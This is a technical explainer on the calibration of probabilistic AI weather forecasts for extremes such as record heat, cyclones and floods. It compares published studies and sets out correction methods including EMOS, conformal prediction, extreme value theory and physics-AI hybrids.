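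Scores are even less informative about the far tail of a forecast, the part that covers the most extreme values. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, cite a proof that no proper score can distinguish the true distribution from every forecast with the wrong tail. They show that neither combining several scores nor giving extremes more weight solves the problem. A forecast can have the wrong shape above some very high value with almost no effect on its expected score, because outcomes that high almost never occur.

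### Four measures of calibration

| Measure | Calculation | Value for a calibrated forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability diagram | Group forecasts by probability, then plot how often the event followed | Points on the diagonal |
| Spread-skill ratio | The ensemble's standard deviation divided by the typical error of its average | 1 |
| Interval coverage | The share of outcomes inside a forecast range, such as the central 90% | The stated share, here 90% |
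| Occurrence ratio | The sum of the forecast probabilities divided by the number of events | 1 |

If the temperature passed 40 °C on 45 of the 100 days with a forecast of 30%, the point on the reliability diagram lies above the diagonal and the forecast probability was too low. An ensemble with a spread of 1.3 °C and a typical error of 2 °C has a spread-skill ratio of 0.65, which means its members are too similar and the forecast is overconfident. The occurrence ratio is

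$$Q=\frac{\sum_i p_i}{\sum_i o_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast probability in case $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not. If the probabilities over a summer add up to 6 and the event occurs 10 times, $Q$ is 0.6 and the model forecasts the event too rarely.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. If a model forecasts 20% when the correct probability is 10%, and 10% when it is 20%, its occurrence ratio can still be exactly 1. The reliability diagram would show this error, but it needs many cases at each probability, and records rarely contain enough.

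Testers also use histograms that show where each outcome fell within its forecast distribution. The bars should be level, and a U shape means too many outcomes fell near or beyond the ends of the ensemble. Wide bars can hide errors. *On the Calibration of Isotonic Distributional Regression* (Biegert, Resin and colleagues, 2026) tested the method that turns single forecasts into probabilities for the potential CRPS, using three-day wind forecasts from an AI model. A histogram with 100 bars had spikes at simple fractions such as 1/2 and 1/3, which a histogram with 17 bars largely hid. These fractions come up too often because the method estimates probabilities from small groups of past cases. Smoothing removed the spikes but introduced other errors.

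### Two results for record heat

Wessel and colleagues found that IFS-ENS forecasts of 2022 land temperatures had too little spread. The spread-skill ratio was 0.65–0.7 at short lead times and about 0.88 after five days, and the actual temperature was above every ensemble member far more often than below every member. The AI ensembles GenCast and WeatherNext 2 were well calibrated overall, although GenCast had slightly too little spread in its most uncertain forecasts.

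Their occurrence ratio divides observed events by forecast events, the inverse of the ratio Van Velthoven and colleagues use. The table shows both as forecast events divided by observed events, so values below 1 mean the model forecast the event too rarely.

| Forecast | New heat records, three days ahead (Wessel and colleagues) | Heat two standard deviations beyond the record, two days ahead (Van Velthoven and colleagues) |
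|---|---|---|
| IFS-ENS | 0.68 | 8.31 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 1.03 | 0.68 |
| GenCast | 1.04–1.06 across all thresholds | Not tested |
| GenCast-mini | Not tested | 2.52 |
| U-Cast | Not tested | 2.22 |
| ArchesWeatherGen | Not tested | 0.64 |

IFS-ENS forecast new heat records about a third too rarely in one study and very deep ones eight times too often in the other. Both results can be true because the studies counted different events.

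The most important difference is how far the old record was exceeded. Only 28 cases in 2022 were more than two standard deviations beyond it. The IFS-ENS probabilities added up to roughly 230 such cases, a ratio of 8.31, while those of WeatherNext 2 added up to about 19. In 2020, ERA5 contained 62 such cases, measured against records up to 2019. If 62 had occurred in 2022 with the same forecasts, the ratio would have been about 1 for U-Cast and nearly 4 for IFS-ENS. IFS-ENS therefore probably does forecast such heat too often, but whether a particular AI model appears to forecast it too often or too rarely could depend on a few heatwaves.

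An ensemble can also miss ordinary records in most places, because its spread is too small, while forecasting too many records in some others. If it runs 1.5 °C too warm where the monthly maximum has a standard deviation of only 0.5 °C, its forecasts there are three standard deviations too high. A few such places could produce most of the surplus of forecast records.

The choice of reference data explains at most part of the conflict. On the fine grid used by Wessel and colleagues, the operational analysis contains about 28% more heat records than ERA5, so using ERA5 instead would raise the IFS-ENS ratio from 0.68 to roughly 0.87, still far below 8. On the coarse grid used by Van Velthoven and colleagues, the operational analysis has only 21 of the deepest cases, so the same forecasts would have a ratio of about 11. These estimates ignore the weighting of grid cells by area, but they show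 that neither study's result for IFS-ENS comes mainly from its choice of reference. In both studies, however, the old records come from ERA5, and Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that this may penalise IFS-ENS because its model has a slightly different climate.

Resolution probably contributes too. Wessel and colleagues used a 0.25° grid and Van Velthoven and colleagues a 1.5° grid, so each coarse cell covers 36 fine ones. Averaging over a large cell removes much of the local detail that produces the extra records in the operational analysis.

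The two studies also differ in the time of day they cover. Wessel and colleagues scored their three-day forecasts against records for midnight UTC, so their cases include many warm nights. They found IFS-ENS much better calibrated by day than at night. Van Velthoven and colleagues used one record for midnight and noon together, so in most places only the warmer of the two hours could break it. Their result therefore provides little evidence about warm nights, for which IFS-ENS seems to give too low a probability.

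The AI ensembles are well calibrated against the operational analysis, the dataset they start from and had extra training on. Against ERA5, however, Wessel and colleagues found both ensembles strongly overconfident, with spread-skill ratios close to that of IFS-ENS. About half the records at weather stations were also hotter than every AI member predicted, so a probability for a grid cell may not hold at a town's own thermometer.

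### How often and how severe

An occurrence ratio of 1 says nothing about how far temperatures will go beyond the threshold. To check this, testers take the part of each forecast above the threshold $t$ and rescale it to add up to 100%:

$$F_t(y)=\frac{F(y)-F(t)}{1-F(t)}$$

Here $F(y)$ is the forecast probability of a value no higher than $y$. Suppose a forecast gives a 10% chance of more than 40 °C and a 4% chance of more than 41 °C. If the temperature passes 40 °C, the forecast chance that it also passes 41 °C is 4/10, or 40%. Across all days that pass 40 °C, the values of $F_t(y)$ should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

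A forecast has to pass the checks on both occurrence and severity. Allen, Koh and colleagues describe a forecaster whose probabilities match the overall frequency of extremes exactly but who expects them on the wrong days. This forecaster has a perfect occurrence ratio but greatly underestimates how severe the extremes are. A forecaster can also get the severity right while giving every extreme half its true probability.

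GenCast and WeatherNext 2 also passed the severity check for record heat. Wessel and colleagues measured the largest gap between the observed distribution of $F_t(y)$ and a uniform distribution, where 0 is a perfect match, and found it was below 0.02 for both models. This is the best available evidence that an AI ensemble's probabilities can hold beyond a local record. But the check is difficult to apply when no ensemble member exceeds the old record, because the forecast then has nothing above the threshold to rescale.

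### Do forecast ranges fail on extremes?

Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, reported less favourable results for GenCast, the ensemble version of AIFS, and NeuralGCM, a Google model that combines a physics-based core with neural networks. They checked how often temperature and 12-hour rainfall in 2022–2024 fell inside the central 90% range of five-day forecasts. The ranges were generally too narrow, and they contained the outcome even less often when it was above the 95th percentile for that place and date. Asch and colleagues interpret this drop as a failure to represent the likelihood of extremes.

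A forecast's coverage can drop on extremes even when its probabilities are well calibrated. For example, a forecast that always gives the full historical distribution for the date is perfectly calibrated in a stable climate. Its central 90% range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so it covers 90% of all outcomes but none above the 95th percentile.

A perfect forecaster with real skill has the same difficulty. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (2022) simulates one who can predict two-thirds of the variance in the outcome and states the remaining uncertainty correctly. With those settings, the forecaster's 90% ranges would contain only about 70% of outcomes above the 95th percentile. Lower coverage on extremes is therefore normal, because of the forecaster's dilemma. To find a fault, a tester would have to compare the coverage with that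 of a perfect forecaster of equal skill, or use the rescaled tail.

The shortfall over all days is better evidence, because no one selected those days by outcome. Even so, some of it may come from the test itself:

- Asch and colleagues scored the operational version of GenCast against ERA5, the combination in which Wessel and colleagues found it overconfident. The correction helped GenCast's temperature ranges most in places that included the Andes and India, and the two reference datasets differ in high mountains and over South Asia.
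- They ran AIFS with only 25 members and estimated percentiles by interpolating between them. Under the most common interpolation rule, the central 90% range of a perfect 25-member ensemble covers only about 83% of outcomes.

Neither point explains all the results. NeuralGCM had 51 members, and its temperature forecasts were scored against the dataset it learned from. AIFS may even have had an advantage, because its extra training used data from 2021–2023.

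### Cyclones, wind and thunderstorms

Good calibration for heat does not carry over to other hazards. Chalumeau and colleagues compared forecasts of cyclone winds in 2025 with the operational analysis. The AI ensembles FGN and GenCast had too little spread, and the observed winds were too often stronger than every ensemble member. IFS-ENS had too much spread. In an earlier test on storms from 2021–2023, with ERA5 as the reference, the winds in IFS-ENS appeared too strong, but Chalumeau and colleagues attribute this to ERA5, in which cyclones are too weak.

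For wind records over land, the AI models can err in the other direction and forecast too many extremes. Van Velthoven and colleagues found occurrence ratios of 5.32 for WeatherNext 2 and 6.85 for GenCast-mini when forecasting winds two standard deviations beyond the record ten days ahead. A warning service using either model at that range would prepare for several times too many extreme windstorms.

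A single model's calibration can differ between variables. According to *U-Cast* (2026), the U-Cast model's forecasts of surface wind and pressure in 2020 tended to be overconfident in the short to medium range, while its spread for temperature was comparable to that of IFS-ENS.

Calibration differs even more among thunderstorm nowcasts. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) presents reliability diagrams for two AI systems, StormScope and NowcastNet, for forecasts up to three hours ahead. NowcastNet was badly overconfident at every threshold from the 90th to the 99.9th percentile. StormScope was better calibrated, but its forecasts also had too little spread at the longer lead times.

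### EMOS: fitting a distribution to the ensemble

Weather services can correct probabilities after the model has run. A standard method is ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), which replaces the raw ensemble with a smooth distribution. This is how Wessel and colleagues produced their corrected version of IFS-ENS. The steps for one place and lead time are:

1. Collect past forecasts and outcomes.
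2. Fit the outcome to the ensemble average $m$, which corrects a constant or proportional bias. Their version also had terms for the season.
3. Fit the squared errors that remain to the ensemble variance $s^2$, which corrects the spread.
4. For each new forecast, calculate a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and read the probabilities from it.

Without the seasonal terms, the equations are

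$$\mu=a+b\,m,\qquad \sigma^2=\gamma+\delta s^2$$

Suppose the fit gives $a=1$, $b=1$, $\gamma=1$ and $\delta=1.25$, and today's ensemble has a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. The corrected mean is 39 °C and the corrected variance is 2.25, so the corrected standard deviation is 1.5 °C. A bell curve fitted to the raw ensemble gives a 2% chance of passing 40 °C, and the corrected curve gives 25%.

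EMOS corrected most of the overall lack of spread in IFS-ENS, but overcorrected for extremes. The corrected forecasts had an occurrence ratio of 1.12 at the 90th percentile and 1.39 for new records. Wessel and colleagues suggest that the tail of the bell curve is too heavy for record heat. The coefficients are fitted mostly to ordinary days, so the probabilities of extremes depend on the shape of the curve. Reliable probabilities for records therefore require a separate check of the tail, even after a correction that works well on average.

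How much the correction helps also depends on the reference data used to fit it. Wessel and colleagues found that EMOS fitted to the operational analysis had no better CRPS than raw IFS-ENS when scored against ERA5. It beat both operational AI ensembles on the same test when they fitted it to ERA5 instead.

The right distribution depends on the hazard. For rainfall, Asch and colleagues used a skewed extreme-value distribution and moved all the probability below zero to exactly zero, to allow for dry days. They refitted it using only the latest 30 days of outcomes, so it could follow the seasons, but those 30 days would seldom include an extreme.

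Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, propose correcting forecasts of extremes separately. The user divides the possible outcomes into ranges, for example above and below 40 °C. The method first corrects the shape of the forecast within each range, using only past outcomes that fell there. It then rescales the probability of each range to match, on average, how often outcomes fell in it, and joins the ranges into one distribution. In tests on standard datasets, this improved calibration for extremes, which a correction fitted to all outcomes did not always do. In forecasts of electricity prices, it made the probabilities of negative prices much more reliable. They did not test the method on weather. It also needs enough past outcomes in the top range, which a service will not have for temperatures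 beyond the record.

### Online conformal prediction: learning from each miss

Conformal prediction adjusts a forecast range using its past errors, without assuming a bell curve or any other distribution. Asch and colleagues used an online version, which updates the adjustment whenever a new outcome arrives. For a 90% range, the service subtracts a padding $c$ from the forecast's 5th percentile and adds it to the 95th. Once the outcome is known, it updates the padding:

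$$c_{\text{new}}=c_{\text{old}}+\eta\,(\text{miss}-0.1)$$

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the padded range and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ sets the step size. With $\eta$ = 1 °C, each miss widens the range by 0.9 °C on both sides and each success narrows it by 0.1 °C.

Suppose the ensemble's range is 30–38 °C and the padding is 0.5 °C, so the service forecasts 29.5–38.5 °C. If the temperature reaches 39.2 °C, the forecast has missed and the padding rises to 1.4 °C. If the next nine outcomes all fall inside the forecast ranges, the padding returns to 0.5 °C. The padding stays level only when 10% of forecasts miss, which is the service's target.

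The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After $T$ forecasts,

$$\text{share of misses}=0.1+\frac{c_{\text{end}}-c_{\text{start}}}{\eta T}$$

If the padding has grown from 0 to 5 °C over 1,000 forecasts, the share of misses is 10.5%. The padding cannot grow without limit, because once the range covers every possible temperature, misses stop and the padding shrinks. The last term therefore approaches zero as $T$ increases, however poor the original forecasts are.

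If temperatures span 60 °C and forecasts run five days ahead, the proof for this version guarantees only that the miss rate is within 6.5 percentage points of the target, even after 1,000 forecasts. Asch and colleagues used a variant that adjusts percentiles instead of degrees, and its miss rate came within one percentage point of the target in days. The corrected ranges had nearly perfect reliability diagrams, closer to the diagonal than those of EMOS, and the CRPS hardly changed. For extremes, temperature coverage improved but stayed too low, and rainfall coverage improved only marginally.

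### Why the guarantee does not cover the next record

The formula counts misses regardless of when they happen. Over 1,000 days, a 90% range can miss 100 times and still meet its target. If 50 of the 1,000 days are above the 95th percentile, those misses can include all 50. Asch and colleagues state that the guarantee does not apply to extremes taken separately.

The forecast range may also be at its narrowest when a record heatwave begins, because during a long spell of ordinary weather, each temperature that falls within the range narrows it. With five-day forecasts, the service can't detect the first miss until the day it happens, so the first forecast it can widen is for five days later, when many heatwaves would be over.

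The method also pads both ends of the range equally. After a run of unexpectedly hot days, it lowers the bottom as much as it raises the top, even though the forecasts erred only by being too cool. Asch and colleagues expect separate corrections for the two ends to help. They also adjust each place and lead time independently, which breaks the correlations between them. A service can therefore no longer estimate the chance of five dangerous days in a row by counting the ensemble members that show them.

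*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains that classical conformal prediction loses its guarantee for very rare events, when the permitted miss rate is below $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of past cases used for the correction. A 99.9% range needs at least 999 cases, but a year of daily forecasts supplies only 365.

*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes overcoming this limit by fitting a distribution from extreme value theory to the largest past errors and extending it beyond the data. The resulting ranges have better properties than the classical ones at high confidence levels. But their reliability depends on whether errors in an unprecedented event follow the pattern of earlier large errors. If the model fails in a new way, as FourCastNet did with cyclones stronger than any in its training data, past errors may not show how wide the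 range needs to be.

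## Finding and correcting the causes of underestimated extremes

If a model forecasts 38 °C and the temperature reaches 42 °C, forecasters cannot identify the cause from the error alone, because several faults produce the same shortfall. Even a perfect forecast of the average outcome falls short on days selected because they turned out to be extreme. To find the cause, forecasters have to check how the shortfall changes with lead time, with the reference data and over the years.

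| Cause | Sign | Correction | Hardest test so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging by a single forecast | Extremes fade as lead time grows | Train an ensemble | Records of 2022, mostly with success |
| Blurred training data | Forecasts match ERA5 but are too weak against instruments, even at short lead times | Train further on finer data | Records of 2020, which the model still underestimated |
| Too few strong events in training | Ensembles fall short too, mainly on types of event with few examples | Add simulated extremes | None with a weather forecast model |
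| A ceiling on the output | The forecast flattens as its inputs become more extreme | Fit the tail with extreme value theory | The 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, which passed the fitted limit |
| A warmer climate | Errors grow from year to year | Keep updating the model | Average errors only |

Hybrid systems, which combine an AI model with a physics-based one, can reduce several of these faults at once. Nearly all tests of these systems cover ordinary extremes, and the main exception is a study of one unprecedented flood in China. Messori and colleagues describe three other approaches as largely untested on events outside the training data: simulations of warmer climates, physical constraints and further training on high-resolution analyses.

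### Averaging

Averaging affects every forecast, so a tester can measure it without waiting for a record. Husain, Separovic and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging data-driven weather models for improving numerical weather prediction skill*, split forecasts into waves of different lengths. For each length, they compared the variability in the forecasts with the variability in the analyses:

$$R=\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{forecast}}}{V_{\text{analysis}}}}$$

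A ratio of 1 means the forecasts contain the right amount of detail at that scale, and a lower ratio means they are too smooth. The ratio stayed close to 1 at every lead time for GEM, the Canadian physics-based model. GraphCast's forecasts were too smooth at scales below about 1,000 km after one day, and below 2,500–2,700 km after three to five days. Those scales include a cyclone's core and most bands of intense rain.

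The best-tested remedy is to train the model as an ensemble from the start, as was done with the AI ensembles that beat IFS-ENS on the heat and cold records of 2022. If a model predicts averages, running it from 50 slightly different starting states mostly gives 50 slightly different averages. Ensembles improvised this way did worst in the tests by Almeida and colleagues. In the same tests, the AIFS ensemble distinguished extremes from other cases significantly better than IFS-ENS, up to five days ahead for rain and six for temperature. The ensembles tested on records were also newer than the single-forecast models, so their training objective may not explain the whole improvement.

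A service that needs a single forecast could change the loss function used to train its model. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) proposes a modified version designed to remove the reward for blurring.

### Blurred training data

A model trained on ERA5, in which storms are weaker than they were in reality, already underestimates storm strength in the first few hours of the forecast, before averaging has had much effect. Only a comparison with instrument measurements reveals the error.

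By day five, the two causes are hard to separate. Husain and colleagues compared GraphCast's five-day forecasts with North American station observations and found that the strongest 1% of winds were about 3 m/s too weak. Summer temperatures in the middle and upper part of the range were 2–4 °C too low. They attribute the errors to the missing fine detail, but also suggest that differences between the surface conditions in ERA5 and in the Canadian analyses contributed.

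Further training on newer or finer data improves average scores, even with a short record. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) retrained GraphCast on about two years of Canadian analyses. When started from those analyses, the retrained model beat both the original version and the Canadian physics-based forecast. Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts*, compared two versions of an AIFS model inside a hybrid system. The version with extra training on 2016–2023 data scored up to 10% better than the one with extra training on 2016–2020 data, but they could not tell whether the gain came from more data or more recent data.

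Training on a finer regional dataset helps a model forecast local rain. Baño-Medina and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a 6 km reanalysis of western and central North America and the North Pacific, together with ERA5 for the rest of the world. One of the baselines was a coarser model of similar design, so the new model's better forecasts of extreme rain in the western United States probably come largely from the finer data.

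The evidence on stronger events is less encouraging. After extra training on ECMWF's analyses, GraphCast still underestimated the records of 2020, and GenCast and FGN still made cyclones too weak. Messori and colleagues describe FuXi-Extreme, another approach that uses a diffusion model to add fine detail to FuXi's surface forecasts. In global tests, it forecast extreme rain, wind and temperature better than both FuXi and HRES, but HRES was still better at forecasting cyclone intensity when judged against official storm records. A warning service should therefore check a correction against measurements of the hazard it warns about.

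### Too few strong events in training

This fault is likely when an ensemble with realistic detail still underestimates extremes, especially for a type of storm with few strong examples in the training data. The FourCastNet experiment on cyclones is the clearest case, and it suggests adding simulated extremes where real ones are missing. However, to sample an extreme event well, an ordinary climate simulation would need to run for at least ten times the event's return period, which is 10,000 simulated years for a once-in-1,000-years heatwave.

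Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, reduced this cost by using an AI model to decide which simulations were worth continuing. They worked with PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model, and looked for week-long heatwaves in France and the US Midwest:

1. They trained an AI model on 100 years of PlaSim output.
2. They started 400 PlaSim simulations in early July.
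3. At set times, the AI model forecast how hot each simulation would be at the beginning of August.
4. The algorithm duplicated the most promising simulations and stopped the least promising ones.
5. To keep the probabilities correct, each copy counted for proportionally less. If a simulation became four equal copies, for instance, each would count for a quarter.

The method estimated return periods accurately up to 50,000 years, the limit of the very large set of simulations that the researchers treated as the truth. Estimates from 400 ordinary simulations were accurate only up to about 50 years. For a 10,000-year heatwave, the method generally produced examples with about 100 times less computation than ordinary simulation, although the gain in the precision of the probability estimate was closer to tenfold for the rarest events in France.

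The AI model could not have done this alone. When Lancelin and colleagues ran it 50,000 times, the return periods it estimated were wrong even for events expected every few decades. It was still accurate enough to rank the simulations, while PlaSim's equations produced the heatwaves.

Lancelin and colleagues propose using such simulated heatwaves to train AI models, but they did not test this or examine how closely PlaSim's rare events resemble real ones. A forecast model trained on them would also learn PlaSim's errors, so the decisive experiment would be to add the simulated events to a model's training data and then use it to forecast real record-breaking events absent from that data.

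Extremes generated entirely by AI could also mislead forecast models trained on them. In *Extremes on Rewind*, Lin, Chien and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 possible histories of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, each 66 hours long and ending in the same extreme state. Every history began warmer than the real weather and then stayed roughly steady, whereas the real heatwave built up rapidly. Lin and colleagues had not tuned their model for this task and did not expect every history to be physically realistic. A forecast model trained on these histories could learn that such extreme heat occurs only after a warm start, and so miss a heatwave that develops quickly.

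### Extending the tail with extreme value theory

Neural networks extrapolate badly because they make almost no assumptions about how the data arise, according to *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*. This makes them flexible where data are plentiful, but leaves their behaviour arbitrary where there are none. Extreme value theory adds an assumption about the tail. Above a high enough threshold $u$, most common distributions have nearly the same form, the generalized Pareto distribution:

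$$P(X>x\mid X>u)\approx\left(1+\xi\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The left side is the probability that a value exceeds $x$, given that it exceeds $u$. The scale $\sigma$ sets how far values typically go beyond the threshold, and the shape $\xi$ sets how quickly the probability falls. A positive shape gives a heavy tail, and a shape of zero gives an exponential tail, $e^{-(x-u)/\sigma}$. A negative shape, which is common for temperature, implies an upper limit of $u-\sigma/\xi$.

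Suppose a service sets $u$ at 38 °C and estimates $\sigma$ as 1.5 °C. The chance that a day above 38 °C also passes 42 °C depends heavily on the shape:

| Shape $\xi$ | Upper limit | Chance of passing 42 °C |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 43 °C | 0.5% |
| −0.2 | 45.5 °C | 2.2% |
| −0.1 | 53 °C | 4.5% |
| 0 | None | 6.9% |

If the true shape is −0.2, an estimate from 50 independent values has a standard error of about 0.11. The data therefore could not reliably distinguish the first three rows, even though their probabilities differ by a factor of nearly ten.

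To forecast the chance of an extreme temperature, the service multiplies the day's forecast probability of passing the threshold by the fitted tail's probability that a day past the threshold also reaches the extreme. Suppose the forecast gives a 30% chance of passing 38 °C, and the fitted tail, with a shape of −0.2, gives a day above 38 °C a 2.2% chance of also passing 42 °C. The chance of passing 42 °C is then 0.3 × 0.022, or about 0.7%. More advanced versions also let the tail's scale and shape depend on the day's weather.

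The calculation depends on these assumptions:

- The threshold is high enough for the approximation to hold. Raising it makes the approximation better but leaves fewer values to fit.
- The values are independent. Hot days come in runs, so a service would usually keep only the peak of each heatwave.
- The values come from one stable distribution. Warming violates this unless the fit allows for it.
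- The most extreme events continue the pattern of the moderately extreme ones.

The last two assumptions can fail badly. *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (Risser, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, in which temperatures went well above the upper limit that the correction itself, based on extreme value theory, had set for the region.

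Risser and colleagues also tested the method against a much larger ensemble. They used SFNO models trained on data for 1979–2016 to run 7,424 forecasts from each day of summer 2023, then the hottest summer on record. They fitted the version of the theory designed for maxima to 58 members of this ensemble and compared its estimate of the 99.9th percentile with the full ensemble's. The estimate was about 0.25 °C too low on average, but more than 1 °C too low in some regions and as much as 4 °C in a few places. Errors that large could easily change whether a service issues a heat alert. The 95% uncertainty intervals were 2.7 °C wide on average, yet contained the full ensemble's value in only 91.7% of places.

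A fast AI model lets a service run more forecasts instead of extrapolating from a few. The full 7,424-member ensemble missed 0.6% of the observed temperatures, compared with 5.8% for the 50-member IFS-ENS. Much of that difference comes from size, since even a perfectly calibrated ensemble of 50 would miss 2–4%, depending on whether misses at the cold end count. But a perfectly calibrated ensemble as large as the full one would miss at most 0.03%, so the extra members did not correct all of the model's errors. Risser and colleagues did not separate local records from other hot days, so their results are evidence about an unusually hot summer the model had not trained on, not a direct test of records.

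Extreme value theory also cannot restore information that a model has already lost. If an LSTM river model is near the highest flow it can predict, it gives nearly the same flow for a large storm and a far larger one, so a tail distribution fitted to its output alone cannot be used to distinguish them.

### Updating a model as the climate warms

In *Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether small, continual corrections can replace repeated retraining. They trained Microsoft's Aurora on ERA5 data for 1959–1968 only, then ran it through 1969–2022 in order. Each time the real outcome became available, they updated two corrections and left the original network unchanged.

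The first correction responds to the current weather. It adjusts the last part of the network, but only along a limited set of directions in which small changes had most affected past errors. The second is a running memory of the error $e$ that remains at each place:

$$b_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,b_{\text{old}}+\alpha e,\qquad \alpha=1-2^{-\Delta t/H}$$

Here $b$ is the stored correction, $\Delta t$ is the time between updates and $H$ is the half-life of the memory. With daily updates and a half-life of seven days, the best setting overall, each new error has a weight of about 9%. For each variable, a separate weight between 0 and 1 controls how much of the stored correction the system adds to the forecast. This weight rises when the correction has been improving the forecast and falls when it has not.

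Without updates, the root-mean-square error of the temperature forecasts rose from about 0.55 to 0.61 °C over the 54 years (mean squared error rose from about 0.30 to 0.37 K²). With updates, it stayed near 0.50 °C (0.25 K²). The errors without updates were larger in years when temperatures differed more from those of 1959–1968 (correlation 0.84), and the updates helped more in those years (correlation 0.79).

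This is good evidence that updating keeps average temperature forecasts from getting worse. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the observations used in ERA5 also changed greatly over those decades. In six-hour forecasts, the updates cut the squared error by 23% for temperature but by less than 2% for surface wind.

Xiong and colleagues did not evaluate forecasts of record-breaking weather, and the memory adapts slowly relative to the length of a heatwave. If forecasts suddenly become 2 °C too cool, the memory has corrected only about 0.8 °C of the error after five days. It would then make forecasts too warm for a while after the heat ended. The correction that depends on current weather could react faster, but this would have to be tested on extremes.

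### Steering a physics-based model with an AI forecast

Spectral nudging pulls only the large-scale patterns of a physics-based forecast towards an AI forecast. This combines the AI model's skill at predicting broad weather patterns with the physics-based model's finer detail.

The AI model runs first. At each step of the physics-based model, the computer separates out the long waves in the temperature and wind fields and moves them slightly towards the AI forecast:

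$$F_{\text{new}}=F_{\text{physics}}+\frac{\Delta t}{\tau}\left[F_{\text{AI}}-F_{\text{physics}}\right]_{\text{large scales}}$$

$F$ is a field such as temperature, $\Delta t$ is the step length and $\tau$ sets the strength of the pull. Canada's weather service and ECMWF both use steps of 7.5 minutes and a $\tau$ of 12 hours, so each step closes about 1% of the gap. If nothing else acted on it, a gap of 4 °C would shrink to 1.5 °C in 12 hours. Husain and colleagues found that a much weaker pull blurred the forecast, because it blended two different forecasts, and that a much stronger one caused errors over mountains.

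| | Canadian system | ECMWF system |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based model | GEM | IFS |
| AI model | GraphCast | A special version of AIFS |
| Wavelengths steered | Above about 2,500 km | Above about 2,000 km |
| Heights steered | About 1.5 to 10 km | From the surface to the tropopause, the top of the weather layer |
| Gain in useful lead time | 12–18 hours | 12–18 hours, and up to 1.5 days in the tropics |
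| Extra computing for the physics-based model | 25% | 13% |

Both systems kept the fine detail of the physics-based forecast. In the Canadian tests, wind and temperature extremes stayed close to GEM's and were much more realistic than GraphCast's. In winter over North America, the system gave fewer false alarms for heavy rain without missing more heavy rain. It made little difference in summer, when the broad weather pattern controls rainfall less.

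Polichtchouk and colleagues ran the ECMWF system daily from June 2024 to February 2026 and counted "busts", six-day forecasts in which the broad pattern was badly wrong. The number fell from 32 to 17 across Europe, North America and East Asia. This matters for warnings because a bust can miss a storm completely. The system also reduced cyclone track errors by up to 50 km, while intensity forecasts stayed about as accurate as before.

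They then compared forecasts with observations from weather stations in the Northern Hemisphere, using a threshold-weighted error. Compared with the ordinary IFS, errors fell by up to 9% for temperatures above 35 °C or below −10 °C. For daily rain above 30 mm, they fell by up to 5% in hills and mountains in summer, with a slight, non-significant increase in winter. Forecasts of strong winds improved a little at longer lead times. These thresholds describe ordinary extremes (35 °C is routine in many places), so the results do not show how the system handles a new record.

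A hybrid can also reproduce the AI model's errors. Over Asia in summer, GraphCast's large-scale forecasts were worse than GEM's, and nudging GEM towards them made its upper-air forecasts worse too. The same could happen in a record heatwave with an unusual large-scale pattern. In the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, GraphCast had larger errors than HRES at the peak, so nudging HRES towards GraphCast might have made its forecast worse.

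An ensemble would make that risk easier to see. In *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (2026), ECMWF researchers steer each IFS member towards a different member of the AIFS ensemble. If the AI members differ in the broad pattern, the hybrid ensemble keeps those differences.

### The North China floods of 2023

Another kind of hybrid uses an AI model only outside the region of interest. A regional physics-based model needs a global forecast for the weather arriving at its edges. Xu, Zhao and Zhao (2024) used Pangu-Weather for this, instead of the American GFS, for the unprecedented rain that fell on North China between 29 July and 1 August 2023. The regional model calculated the rainfall from its own equations, so the totals in the AI model's training data did not limit how much rain it could predict.

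For rainfall above 400 mm, the AI-driven forecasts reached a threat score of 0.1 up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with three days for the GFS-driven forecasts. A threat score (also called the critical success index) of 0.1 is low, meaning one hit for every nine misses and false alarms combined. At that accuracy, a forecast more than a week ahead could justify checking reservoirs and moving equipment, but not evacuating particular towns.

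This is the most direct evidence that a hybrid can help with an unprecedented downpour. Xu and colleagues tested the method on a second extreme event, but both events were chosen for their severity, so they don't show how often the method would forecast 400 mm when little rain falls. The baseline, GFS, has also been less accurate than ECMWF's physics-based model at forecasting cyclone tracks, so a better global forecast might have narrowed the gap.

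### Neural networks inside a physics-based model

NeuralGCM's physical core solves the equations of motion for the large-scale flow, and a neural network replaces the parameterisations for clouds, thunderstorms and other small-scale processes. Google trained the two together, so the network learned to work with the equations.

A physical core removes only part of the extrapolation problem. The core uses the same equations in unprecedented weather, but the network must still estimate the effects of clouds and storms in conditions absent from its training data. The October 2026 tests of AI ensembles on record-breaking weather did not include NeuralGCM.

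A neural network can also replace a single slow calculation within a weather model. Messori and colleagues describe one in the Korean weather model that computes radiation up to 2,000 times faster than the usual formula, without significantly degrading rain or temperature forecasts. The computing time saved could be used to run the model on a finer grid, which would help with local extremes, but few studies have tested such components on extreme events.

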